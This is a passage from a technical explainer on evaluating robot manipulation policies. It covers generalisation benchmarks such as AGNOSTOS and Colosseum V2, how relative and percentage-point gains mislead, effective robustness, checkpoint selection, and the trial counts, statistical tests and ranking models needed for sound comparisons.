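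The 23 tasks are split into two levels. The 13 in Level 1 share either a type of object, such as cups, or a type of motion, such as stacking, with the training tasks. The 10 in Level 2 share neither. Each model attempts every task 75 times, in three runs of 25.

The AGNOSTOS team tested 17 existing models, and none generalised well. The table gives success rates in percent for four of them and for the team's own method, X-ICM, with a smaller and a larger language model. The averages for the two levels are rounded.

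| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | All 23 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct, trained only on the 18 tasks | 19 | 8 | 14.0 |
| OpenVLA | 17 | 9 | 13.6 |
| VoxPoser | 18 | 12 | 15.6 |
| π0 | 22 | 12 | 17.5 |
| X-ICM, 7 billion parameters | 29 | 17 | 23.5 |
| X-ICM, 72 billion parameters | 38 | 20 | 30.1 |

Large-scale pretraining helped surprisingly little. Of the pretrained models, π0 scored only 3.5 points higher than PerAct, which had no pretraining on real robot data, and OpenVLA scored slightly lower than PerAct.

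The Level 2 averages make the models look better than they are, because one of the ten tasks, labelled "USB", was easy for most of them. π0 succeeded at it in 97.3% of attempts but averaged about 2.5% on the other nine tasks. A task can evidently share no object or motion with the training set and still be simple, so the levels measure distance from the training tasks better than they measure difficulty.

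That distance is also uncertain for pretrained models. The levels compare the test tasks with the 18 RLBench tasks, not with all of π0's pretraining data. π0 succeeded 85.3% of the time at a task involving a fridge, but the benchmark doesn't show whether the model's pretraining data included robots using fridges. The team excluded tasks that appeared in two models' earlier simulated training, but the same check would be hard to run on a large collection of real-world data.

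### Demonstrations written out as text

X-ICM leaves the planning to an ordinary language model that has never trained on robot data. It works in four steps:

1. An image-generating model learns from the 3,600 demonstrations to predict the final scene from the first image and the instruction.
2. For a new task, X-ICM compares the features of its predicted outcome and its instruction with those of every demonstration, and picks the 18 most similar demonstrations.
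3. It writes each of these out as text. The objects become names with coordinates, such as "block: [52, 50, 19]", and each key action becomes seven numbers for the gripper's position, its angles and whether it is open.
4. The language model reads the 18 examples, then the new instruction and object positions, and writes the key actions for the new task.

The similarity in the second step is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features, f_new and f_demo:

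R = (f_new · f_demo) ÷ (|f_new| × |f_demo|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The retrieved demonstrations may show different objects, as long as the instruction and the expected change in the scene are similar.

The paper reports that the smaller version of X-ICM outperforms π0 by 6.0 percentage points and VoxPoser, an earlier method that also uses a language model to plan, by 7.9 points. The comparison with VoxPoser is fairer because both methods receive the objects' true positions in simulation. π0 has to locate the objects from camera images, so some of X-ICM's lead over it may come from better information about the scene.

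Using a larger language model in X-ICM added 6.6 points with the same demonstrations, which suggests that general reasoning helps with unfamiliar tasks. The gains were uneven. On the knife task, the larger version of X-ICM succeeded in 69.3% of attempts and π0 in 5.3%, but on the fridge task X-ICM succeeded in only 12.7%. X-ICM generates its whole plan from the first view of the scene, so it cannot revise the plan if an object slips.

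Other papers have since tested their methods on AGNOSTOS. *Decompose and Recompose* (2026), for example, evaluates its method on the same 23 tasks and on a real robot arm.

### A general model in charge of ready-made skills

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a newer system from Stanford and Caltech, applies a similar division of labour to a humanoid robot. It connects OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1. The model chooses from a library of existing skills, including walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer, but does not produce the motions itself. After each action it receives a report of the outcome, so it can change its next decision if something fails.

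The robot first explores the kitchen and records video, depth images and laser scans. The model uses these to build a simulated copy of the room, which helps it keep track of objects that are out of view. A person can then give an instruction such as "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" In the filmed run, the robot used its stored images to work out which drawer to open, fetched the medicine, handed it over and threw away a spoiled carton. In another run, it gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away milk and juice cartons.

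Huh and colleagues present both tasks as filmed demonstrations and report no success rate or number of attempts, so the videos show that the system can do these tasks but not how often it succeeds. The kitchen was new to the robot and nobody trained a policy there, but the robot mapped the room before it received its tasks. This makes the test easier than one in which the robot has to start work as soon as it arrives.

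In the air-fryer test, π0.7 carried out unfamiliar steps from a plan that a person supplied. HomeBody's general model makes the plan itself, but every step comes from the skill library. If a task needs a motion that the library lacks, such as turning an oven knob, the robot cannot perform that motion until someone adds the skill.

### What a convincing test should document

In each of these tests, the system received something besides the instruction.

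| Test | Who or what planned the steps | Help or preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Air fryer, first attempt | π0.7 | No coaching |
| Air fryer, coached | A person | A command for each step |
| Air fryer, after coaching | A high-level policy | Training on the coached commands |
| AGNOSTOS, X-ICM | A language model | True object positions and 18 demonstrations of other tasks |
| HomeBody | GPT-6 Astra | A skill library and a map of the room |

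A result still counts if the robot had this help, but a report has to state what the help was, because "did an unseen task" could describe any row of the table. When a person coaches the robot, the report should give the unaided score on the same task beside the coached one, along with the number of commands and repeated commands. For each score, it should also give the number of trials and a separate rate for finishing the whole task.

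The claim that a task is unseen needs its own evidence. Researchers should name the data they searched, describe how they searched it and publish the closest episodes they found, as Physical Intelligence did for the air fryer. Searching by label alone isn't enough, because an episode labelled "tidy the counter" could include a robot closing an air fryer. Where practical, retraining without the related episodes and repeating the test would show how much they contributed. Otherwise, an easier check is to test the policy on a task that requires the opposite of a behaviour common in the data.

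Reported success on unseen tasks also depends on how the tasks are chosen. A team could try fifty appliances, film only the three that work, and truthfully report three successes on unseen tasks. AGNOSTOS avoids this by fixing its 23 tasks in advance and publishing every score, including those for a book task and an umbrella task on which no model exceeded 2%. A company could do the same by listing its test tasks before the first trial.

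Finally, evaluators should test the same robot on a task it was trained on, of similar length and difficulty. If π0.7 had also been tested on loading a familiar microwave under the same coaching, comparing its failures on the two tasks would show how much of its trouble with the air fryer came from novelty and how much from a general difficulty with appliances.

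## What a percentage improvement says and leaves out

The same results from testing a policy in new conditions can yield several different numbers. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for a simulated two-armed robot controlled by π0.5. They report an average change in success of −24.0% and a relative change of −63.6%. Both figures can be correct, but neither is the robot's success rate.

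### Two percentages for one effect

Colosseum V2 has 28 tasks, 16 for one robot arm and 12 for two, ranging from lifting a cube to putting the cap on a pen. It also has 19 perturbations, of which eleven change what the cameras see, four change the instruction, three change the size or starting position of objects, and one applies everything at once. A policy attempts each combination of task and perturbation 200 times, for a total of about 106,000 episodes. The simulator runs many copies of a scene in parallel, so a test of this size can finish in under half a day.

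The −24.0% is a difference in percentage points, averaged only over tasks that the policy completes in at least 10% of unperturbed episodes. The −63.6% is a relative change over all tasks. The paper lists the tasks that meet the 10% cutoff only in an online appendix, but its other results limit how many there can be. π0.5's unperturbed success rates on the 12 two-armed tasks average 12.8%, or 154 points in total. The loss on each task can't exceed the unperturbed success rate, so the losses can't total more than 154 points. An average loss of 24 points is therefore possible over at most six tasks, which means the −24.0% leaves out at least half of the two-armed tasks.

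An invented example with three tasks shows how far such figures can diverge.

| Task | Original instruction | Reworded instruction | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 42% | −18 | −30% |
| B | 40% | 10% | −30 | −75% |
| C | 4% | 0% | −4 | −100% |

A 10% cutoff excludes task C, and the average change over the other two tasks is −24 points, compared with −17 points over all three. The three relative changes average −68%, but the average success rate falls from 34.7% to 17.3%, a relative change of −50%.

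Morgan and colleagues sensibly use the cutoff to reduce noise. A 4% success rate over 200 episodes is eight successes, and losing a few of them by chance would look like a large relative fall. But the cutoff also leaves out tasks that a policy can barely do. If it applies to each policy separately, two policies' averages may cover different tasks.

The same arithmetic helps when it is unclear whether a change is relative or in percentage points. When objects started in random positions, the average decrease for π0.5 with two arms was 51.4%. If that means percentage points, the average can cover at most three tasks, and it can cover three only if π0.5 had no successes on any other task and lost all its successes on these three. The figure is therefore either a relative change or an average over two or three tasks.

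The same robot's performance fell by an average of 4.1% across all three changes to object size and position. Larger objects often make a task easier (a bigger banana is easier to scoop up), and the resulting gains offset most of the loss from random positions.

### Losing less from a lower start

Morgan and colleagues compared π0.5 with ACT (Action Chunking Transformers), a much smaller imitation-learning model that they trained from scratch on the benchmark's demonstrations. Sunday's ACT-2 is a different system. The table gives average success in percent and average losses in points.

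| Policy | Arms | Success without changes | Loss under visual changes | Loss with reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | One | 29.3 | 28.6 | 0.3 |
| π0.5 | One | 21.3 | 7.7 | 19.2 |
| ACT | Two | 45.0 | 29.1 | −0.6 |
| π0.5 | Two | 12.8 | 9.9 | 24.0 |

π0.5 loses far fewer points than ACT under the visual changes, but with two arms, ACT probably still succeeds more often after them. The losses cover only tasks above the cutoff, so subtracting them from the success rates gives only a bound. A task below the cutoff can lose at most 10 points, so ACT's average loss over all 12 tasks can't exceed 29.1 points, and at least 16% of its episodes still succeed. π0.5 succeeded in only 13% before the changes. With one arm, the same calculation doesn't show which policy does better.

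Morgan and colleagues describe π0.5 as a better generalist but a worse specialist. They note that the two models' training differed in batch size, learning rate and number of updates, and that π0.5 may have needed more fine-tuning data. The comparison therefore can't show that VLAs in general are worse at such tasks.

ACT's near-zero performance loss when instructions were reworded also needs careful interpretation. Morgan and colleagues suspect that rewording had little effect because ACT's text encoder stayed fixed during training, whereas fine-tuning changed π0.5's. But rewording wouldn't affect a policy that ignores its instructions either, as the LIBERO tests showed.

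### Floors and ceilings

A success rate can't fall below zero, so a policy that starts near zero can lose very little. This is called a floor effect. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) plots each model's drop in success rate against its success rate in the unchanged scene, and the drops close to zero cluster where the unchanged-scene rate was below 20%.

Real robots show the same effect. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared policies on four tasks, including folding shorts and unzipping a bag. OpenVLA and another VLA, RDT-1B, succeeded about 13% of the time in familiar conditions and 6–7% in unfamiliar ones. π0's success rate started at about 72% and fell 13 points with unseen objects. That drop was about twice as large as the weaker models' in points, but it was less than 20% of π0's starting rate, compared with about half of theirs.

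Comparing two fairly strong policies in points can also give a different result from comparing them in shares. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested policies under 20 changes that occur while the robot is working.

| Policy | Without changes | With changes | Loss in points | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 36.4% | 28.2 | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 64.6% | 32.5 | 67% |

OpenVLA-OFT loses more percentage points than OpenVLA when conditions change, but it keeps a larger share of its original success rate. It is the better choice of the two because it succeeds as often under the changed conditions as OpenVLA does under the original ones.

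The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, where several policies score close to 100% and the test can no longer separate those that barely manage the task from those with ability to spare. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), OpenPI, Physical Intelligence's open-source release, ranked below several of the other five models on standard LIBERO. Under six of the LIBERO-Plus perturbations, it came first, averaging 85.3%, ahead of GR00T-N1.7 at 75.1% and FastWAM at 70.7%. The ceiling also limits the gains a method can show, since one that starts at 97% can add at most 3 percentage points, however good it is.

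### Gains without their starting points

A relative figure alone doesn't show the success rates it was calculated from. A robustness table in *DRILL* (2026), a paper on training policies with a learned model of the world, gives only relative drops in success, averaging 18.6% for its best method and 30.2% for the weakest. A drop of about 18.6% could be a fall from 90% to 73% or from 40% to 33%.

Wording can mislead even when a paper reports both scores. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a robot policy called VLAct as "nearly doubling" its baseline's score on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The score rose from 47.5% to 82.5%, a gain of 35 points, or 74%, whereas doubling would have meant reaching 95%. The drop in failures from 52.5% to 17.5%, a reduction of two-thirds, is arguably more impressive.

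*ReCoVLA* (2026) reports a similar result better. Its method for recovering from failed attempts raised success with substituted objects from 10.0% to 53.3%, and the paper gives both scores and calls the difference a gain of 43.3 percentage points. The relative gain would be 433%, in large part because the baseline is weak, as with the 9% baseline for Helix 2.5. On two of the three tasks the baseline had no successes, so a relative gain is undefined.

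### From the simulator to a real arm

Morgan and colleagues also checked whether results in Colosseum V2 match those on a physical robot. In one version of the paper, a straight line predicting the real results from the simulated ones accounts for about half of the variation in the real results (R² = 0.49), based on 35 pairs of results from five tasks.

The version accepted for publication in August 2026 covers three single-arm tasks: raising a cube, rotating an arrow and standing a peg upright. Morgan and colleagues trained ACT on 60 demonstrations of each and changed features such as object size, object colour, background and lighting. The R² averaged 0.798 across separate fits for each task, so differences between tasks don't lower it. Each fit has only about six points, and with so few, unrelated variables would give an R² of 0.2 on average.

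Simulation did not reliably predict the real success rate in these three tasks, but it ranked the perturbations by difficulty in nearly the same order as the real tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.916. To estimate a perturbation's real effect from simulation, a tester also needs two real results from the task, one with no perturbation and one with a different perturbation.

This is useful for finding a policy's weak points using few resources. But both versions tested only one policy on hardware, so we can't tell from them whether the simulator ranks different policies correctly. The three-task version also has no two-armed robot and no reworded instructions, so it can't be used to check the −24.0% figure.

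### Effective robustness

Image-recognition researchers have a more careful way to compare models with different starting scores. They establish how well a typical model of a given accuracy copes with a change, then measure how much better or worse a particular model does. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced this measure as effective robustness.

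They begin with two models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a changed one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is better on both tests but loses 14 points to A's 5. To judge whether B's loss is unusual, they plot many ordinary models by their two accuracies and fit a line. If β(x) is the accuracy that the line predicts on the changed test for a model with standard accuracy x, then the effective robustness of model f is

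ρ(f) = acc_changed(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

The line fits better after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. One such transformation is the probit, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose, for example, that the probit of accuracy under changed conditions is 0.7 times the probit of accuracy under standard conditions.

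| Model | Standard test | Changed test | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 72.2% | +2.8 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.5% | −5.5 |

A does better than its standard accuracy would predict, and B does worse. B is still the more accurate model on the changed images.

Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the plain gain on the changed test after some intervention:

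τ(f′) = acc_changed(f′) − acc_changed(f)

Here f′ is the model with the intervention and f is the same model without it. A useful intervention needs both ρ and τ to be positive. Training on deliberately misleading images, for example, gave models an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with video frames, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so the training made them less accurate on those frames.

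Across 204 ImageNet models, training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped with several natural changes, and it helped only a little. On new photographs of the same kinds of object, the best such models gained one or two points of effective robustness, while another model, trained on 300 million images, gained none. The quantity of data alone does not seem to matter, since *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the size of a training set leaves effective robustness the same.

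### Why a line, and when it breaks

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 models and to tasks such as recognising land use in satellite images and estimating the pose of household objects. R² was above 0.97 on both tasks. Longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings only moved models along the line.

They offer a simple theory of why this happens. Imagine two classes of image as two clouds of points with centres at μ and −μ and random spread σ, separated by a flat boundary. If θ is the direction at right angles to the boundary, with length 1, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the change in conditions multiply the distance between the clouds by a, multiply their spread by c and push the centres in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to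 θ, so the push hardly matters and

Φ⁻¹(acc_changed) ≈ (a/c) × Φ⁻¹(acc_standard)

This is a straight line with the same slope, a/c, for every classifier. The argument holds only if nothing in the training reveals the direction of the push. Pretraining on other data can reveal it, which would put a model above the line.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data does not always hold. In a dataset of tissue samples, models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new one. Adding plain random noise to small photographs reduced the R² of the linear fit to 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. Pretrained models followed the usual line on satellite images but a different one on photographs from wildlife cameras.

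Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse on the changed test.

The way a test is built can also make the trend nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only images that one particular network, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Models weaker than that network score close to chance on it, and scores rise steeply among stronger models. LIBERO-Plus could have a milder version of this problem because it removed tasks that nearly all its baseline models solved.

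No published study appears to have fitted such a line to robot policies. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* comes closest. It finds that rank on the standard tasks does not reliably predict robustness, but it covers only six models, far too few to establish a trend. A proper test would need dozens of policies trained on the same demonstrations, with standard scores spread well below the maximum. VLAs also differ in their pretraining data, so it is hard to say which count as ordinary.

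### Choosing the best checkpoint on the test

Training a policy produces a series of saved copies called checkpoints. Reporting the one with the best test score inflates the result, even if all the checkpoints are equally good. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on 20 episodes. The best of the ten will score 67% on average, which looks like a 17-point gain over an equally good baseline with a single checkpoint. With 200 episodes each, the apparent gain shrinks to about 5 points.

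Running more episodes doesn't solve the other part of the problem. Even if the selected checkpoint really does suit the test conditions better than the others, it was chosen using those conditions, so they are no longer fully unseen.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, examined this in image recognition, where models learn from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and are then tested on a new one, such as sketches. Their testbed, DomainBed, applies the same three selection rules to every method.

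| Selection uses | Procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | Keep back a fifth of the data from each and choose the model that is most accurate on it | The new domain resembles the old ones |
| One training domain at a time | Leave out each domain in turn, test on it, choose the settings with the best average, then retrain on all domains | The new domain differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other |
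| The test domain ("oracle") | Choose the model that is most accurate on data kept back from the new domain | Data from the new domain is available |

They do not consider the oracle rule valid for benchmarking. To limit its advantage, they allowed each method only 20 tries and used only the final checkpoint of each. They recommend that every method come with its own selection rule and that researchers label oracle results as such.

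*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* trained 45,900 networks and found that ordinary training performed at least as well as the best published methods. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. Some of that lead comes from using a larger network than most earlier work did. Part of the progress claimed for specialised methods may likewise have come from differences in networks and model selection.

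Later papers accept the objection to oracle selection but question the alternative, which is to select checkpoints by their accuracy on the training domains. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high accuracy on the training domains often do badly on the test domain, and attributes this to misleading patterns that the training and validation images share. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) still selects on the training domains to avoid leaks from the test data, but acknowledges that this may not be the best criterion.

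In robotics, the usual substitute for testing a policy is validation loss, the policy's error in predicting the actions in demonstrations held out of training. *RACE* (2026) describes two weaknesses of this measure. It penalises deviations from which a robot would easily recover, and it returns the policy to the demonstrator's path after every prediction, so errors never build up. The paper proposes a score based on recordings of successful runs and reports that it ranks checkpoints better than validation loss does.

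Testing every checkpoint on a robot is rarely possible. In a competition described in *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), each team had only a few real-robot evaluations a day. One team chose checkpoints by prediction error, which helped it spot overfitting but did not always match success on the robot. Some researchers therefore choose checkpoints by their test results and disclose this. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling cables, kept the three checkpoints of each policy that performed best in its evaluation episodes and describes the resulting figures as optimistic.

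Benchmarks with many kinds of change allow a compromise similar to the second rule in the table. For instance, researchers could choose a checkpoint by its success under new colours and lighting, then report its success under new camera positions.

Training data can give one policy a similar advantage. SimplerEnv simulates real robot set-ups, and the models tested on it are usually trained on real demonstrations, so a high score suggests that they can cope with the change from reality to simulation. X-VLA, with 0.9 billion parameters, succeeded in 92 of 96 episodes. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate policy with 22 million parameters for each task, using 120 scripted demonstrations recorded in the simulator itself, and together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96. They had hardly any change to cope with, which can't be seen from the score.

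### Questions to put to a claimed gain

- What were the two success rates, and how many trials does each rest on?
- Is the gain in percentage points, or relative to the baseline's score or its failures?
- Which tasks does the average cover, and are they the same for both policies?
- Did either policy start so low that it had little to lose, or so high that it had little to gain?
- Under the changed conditions, which policy succeeds more often?
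- How did the researchers choose the checkpoint, and did the baseline get the same number of tries?
- Did one policy train on data closer to the test?
- If the result comes from a simulator, has anyone compared the same policies on a real robot?

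## How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose a baseline policy puts a carrot on a plate in 10 of 20 trials, and a new policy does so in 14 of 20. Chance alone would often produce a gap this large between two equally good policies, although a paper could correctly report it as a 40% relative improvement.

### What twenty trials can show

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true success rate. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Wilson's formula for the interval works well with few trials. For an observed rate p, n trials and z = 1.96, it is

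[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 14 successes in 20, this gives a range of about 48 to 85%, and for 10 in 20, about 30 to 70%. So the new policy's true rate could be 55% and the baseline's 65%.

Fisher's exact test compares the two policies directly. It takes the 24 successes in the 40 trials as given and calculates how often a random split of them between two groups of 20 would be at least as uneven as 14 to 10, in either direction. The answer, called the p-value, is about 0.33, or a third of the time. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one isn't. The policies may still differ, but these 20 trials of each don't show it.

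Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, so comparing them by eye can't replace the test. For example, 50 successes in 100 trials and 66 in 100 give overlapping intervals (40 to 60% and 56 to 75%), but the p-value is about 0.03.

To plan an experiment, researchers calculate its power, the probability that the test will detect a difference that really exists. For true success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a significance threshold of 5% and 80% power, each policy needs about

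n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. Detecting 70% against 50% takes roughly 93 trials per policy, or about 103 with Fisher's more cautious test. With 20 trials each, the power is at most about 25%. And if the baseline succeeded 10 times in 20, the new policy would need 17 successes for a significant result, so a significant result would make a true gain of 20 points look like 35 or more.

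| True success rates | Gap in points | Trials needed per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 40 | 20 |
| 50% and 70% | 20 | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 10 | 388 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 | 1,565 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 | 435 |

Halving the gap between two policies roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. Robot experiments rarely come close to the larger numbers. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the feasible number at about 10 to 60 trials per setting. For a single policy with at least 36 trials and an observed success rate between 25% and 75%, it gives the 95% interval as about ±1/√n. That is ±14 percentage points for 50 trials and ±5 for 400.

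### Trials that share a home

All these formulas assume independent trials. Ten trials in one home share the same lighting, floor and drawer handles. If the robot can't open the drawers, it may fail all ten trials for the same reason, in which case the later failures add little information to the first.

Statisticians describe the similarity with a correlation ρ between the outcomes of two trials in the same home. At ρ = 0 the trials are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 every trial in a home ends the same way. With m trials in each home, the design effect is

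1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the total number of trials by it gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. The table shows four ways to spread 300 trials, with ρ = 0.2.

| Homes | Trials per home | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.4 | 214 |
| 30 | 10 | 2.8 | 107 |
| 10 | 30 | 6.8 | 44 |

Each additional trial in the same 30 homes would add less information, and no number of them could be worth more than 150 independent trials (30 ÷ 0.2). The value ρ = 0.2 is an assumption, but if it held for Helix 2.5's 420 attempts in 30 homes, the margin of error on its 56% success rate would be about 9 percentage points, instead of 5 if the attempts were independent. The results for each home are worth publishing because they would let readers estimate ρ.

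A team comparing two policies can remove much of this problem by running both in the same homes from the same starting layouts, so that a difficult home lowers both scores. Suppose the 20 carrot trials used the same 20 layouts for both policies, and both succeeded in nine, both failed in five, only the new policy succeeded in five, and only the baseline in one. The totals are still 14 and 10, but only the six layouts where the outcomes differ help distinguish the policies. A split of five to one or more extreme has a p-value of about 0.22. Pairing makes the evidence somewhat stronger, but still not strong enough to conclude that the new policy is better.

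### Blind trials at the Toyota Research Institute

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) applies these principles to the common claim that training on many tasks first makes a robot better at each one. The team, at the Toyota Research Institute, pretrained a policy, which it calls a large behaviour model, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and then fine-tuned it on one task at a time. The baseline was a policy with the same architecture trained only on that task.

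The evaluation included about 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each policy had 50 real trials and 200 simulated trials per task and condition. For each real starting layout, an operator ran all the policies in random order without knowing which was which. Before each run, the operator rearranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image. Blinding matters because the operator also decided when a robot was stuck and the run should end. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the runs and disagreed with the original success score in 2.3% of those.

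Barreiros and colleagues compared every pair of policies within each task. Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive, so they divided the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, which is three for three policies (the Bonferroni correction). They didn't correct across tasks, so a few of the many single-task results may still be false positives.

On average across tasks, the fine-tuned model beat the baseline in both familiar and changed conditions. The changes were mostly visual, such as new lighting, textures and camera settings. The next table shows the number of simulated tasks in which the fine-tuned model's lead was statistically significant.

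| Simulated tasks | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tasks included in pretraining | 3 | 10 |
| 3 short tasks left out of pretraining | 2 | 3 |
| 5 long tasks left out, by success rate | 3 | 1 |
| The same 5 tasks, by share of steps completed | 4 | 4 |

The rise from 3 to 10 tasks suggests that pretraining helps most when the scene changes. The overall lead on these 16 tasks also widened. On the long tasks, the number of significant results fell from three to one, probably because of a floor effect, but the policies still differed in the share of steps they completed on four tasks.

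On five long real-world tasks left out of pretraining, including slicing an apple and fitting a bicycle's brake rotor, the fine-tuned model had a significantly higher success rate than the baseline in two and completed significantly more steps in four. Both policies trained on 229 to 533 demonstrations of each task, so the experiment shows that pretraining makes new tasks easier to learn. It doesn't show that a robot can do them zero-shot. For setting a breakfast tray, the pretrained model trained on only 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a baseline trained on all of them.

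The lack of a significant difference on a task doesn't show that two policies perform equally well. With 50 trials per policy and a baseline success rate near 50%, the test has 80% power only for gaps of about 27 percentage points or more. With 200 trials per policy, the gap must still be about 14 points. Barreiros and colleagues say that many of their effects were measurable only with unusually large samples, and warn that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

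However, running more trials doesn't reveal or correct the error caused by a badly chosen rule for when a trial ends. Operators let real robots continue as long as they were making progress, while the simulator stopped every run at a fixed time. The fine-tuned model turned a mug the right way up in 88% of real trials, but would have scored 50% under the simulator's time limit. This 38-point difference is larger than the sampling error of 50 trials.

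### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Stopping as soon as one policy is clearly ahead, or adding ten more trials when the p-value is 0.07, makes false positives more likely with an ordinary significance test, because each look at the data is another chance for a lucky streak to cross the threshold. Five evenly spaced looks raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start. Snyder and colleagues' version, called STEP, works as follows:

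1. The evaluator chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 5%, and the largest number of trials per policy that the budget allows.
2. A program spreads the 5% evenly over all the points at which the evaluator might stop.
3. For each of these points, it marks the combinations of successes that justify stopping. It marks as many as it can while ensuring that two equally good policies would rarely reach one of them, with the total risk never exceeding the allowance so far.
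4. The evaluator runs each policy once, adds up the successes and looks up whether to declare a winner or continue. If the trials run out first, the test gives no verdict.

Snyder and colleagues used STEP in four comparisons on real robots. The table includes Octo, an open robot policy older than OpenVLA.

| Comparison | Success rates over all trials | Trials per side | STEP decided after |
|---|---|---|---|
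| Fold a towel: early or later checkpoint | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Wipe up a spill: unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on plate: clutter in 40% or 20% of trials | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Carrot on plate: Octo or OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

The second row shows a generalisation gap of 52 points, which STEP detected after eight trials on each side. Gaps of 8 and 9 points were still undecided after 100. Snyder and colleagues calculate that, if those were the true differences, the evaluator would have to allow for about 500 trials per side. A higher limit adds few trials when the difference is large. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 delayed the towel decision only from 19 trials to 23.

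The guarantee still depends on independent trials. The towel experiment repeated each of five starting layouts ten times, and the spill experiment used one checkered towel and one tall mug as its unfamiliar objects. The spill result is therefore convincing for that towel and mug but is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar objects in general.

Stopping early also leaves the size of the difference uncertain. Six successes in eight trials give an interval of 41 to 93% for the success rate, and a test that stops when the gap looks large tends to stop when chance has exaggerated it. An evaluator who wants to know how much performance drops in a new kitchen, not just whether it drops, needs to run more trials after the test has detected a difference.

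### Seven laboratories and no fixed task list

A single laboratory can repeat a few tasks many times, but the design effect is a reason to try many scenes once each. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised such an evaluation across seven academic institutions, all using the Franka arm and cameras of the DROID project. They compared seven policies that could work in new scenes without further training.

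A central server assigns two policies to an evaluator without revealing their names. The evaluator chooses any scene, writes any instruction, and runs both policies from closely matched starting layouts. The evaluator then records which policy did better, why, and a progress score from 0 to 100 for each. Only the two runs in a pair have to match, so laboratories don't need to reproduce each other's scenes.

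The simplest way to turn 612 such pairs into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Two policies of equal ability each win half of their comparisons, and a policy whose ability is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73% of them. A computer finds the abilities that best fit the recorded preferences. Some pairs can be compared less often than others, because results against shared opponents help place them on the same scale.

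This model ignores the task, although a very easy or very hard task hardly separates two policies, and a policy may be good at opening drawers but poor at folding. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into T hidden groups of tasks:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ ν_t × σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τ_t) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τ_t)]

The sum runs over the groups t. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. ν_t is the share of comparisons in group t, τ_t is the group's difficulty, and ψ adjusts for a policy that is unusually good or bad at it. Each term multiplies the chance that A manages the task by the chance that B doesn't. The researchers choose how many groups there should be, and the fitting procedure then infers the groups from the preferences alone.

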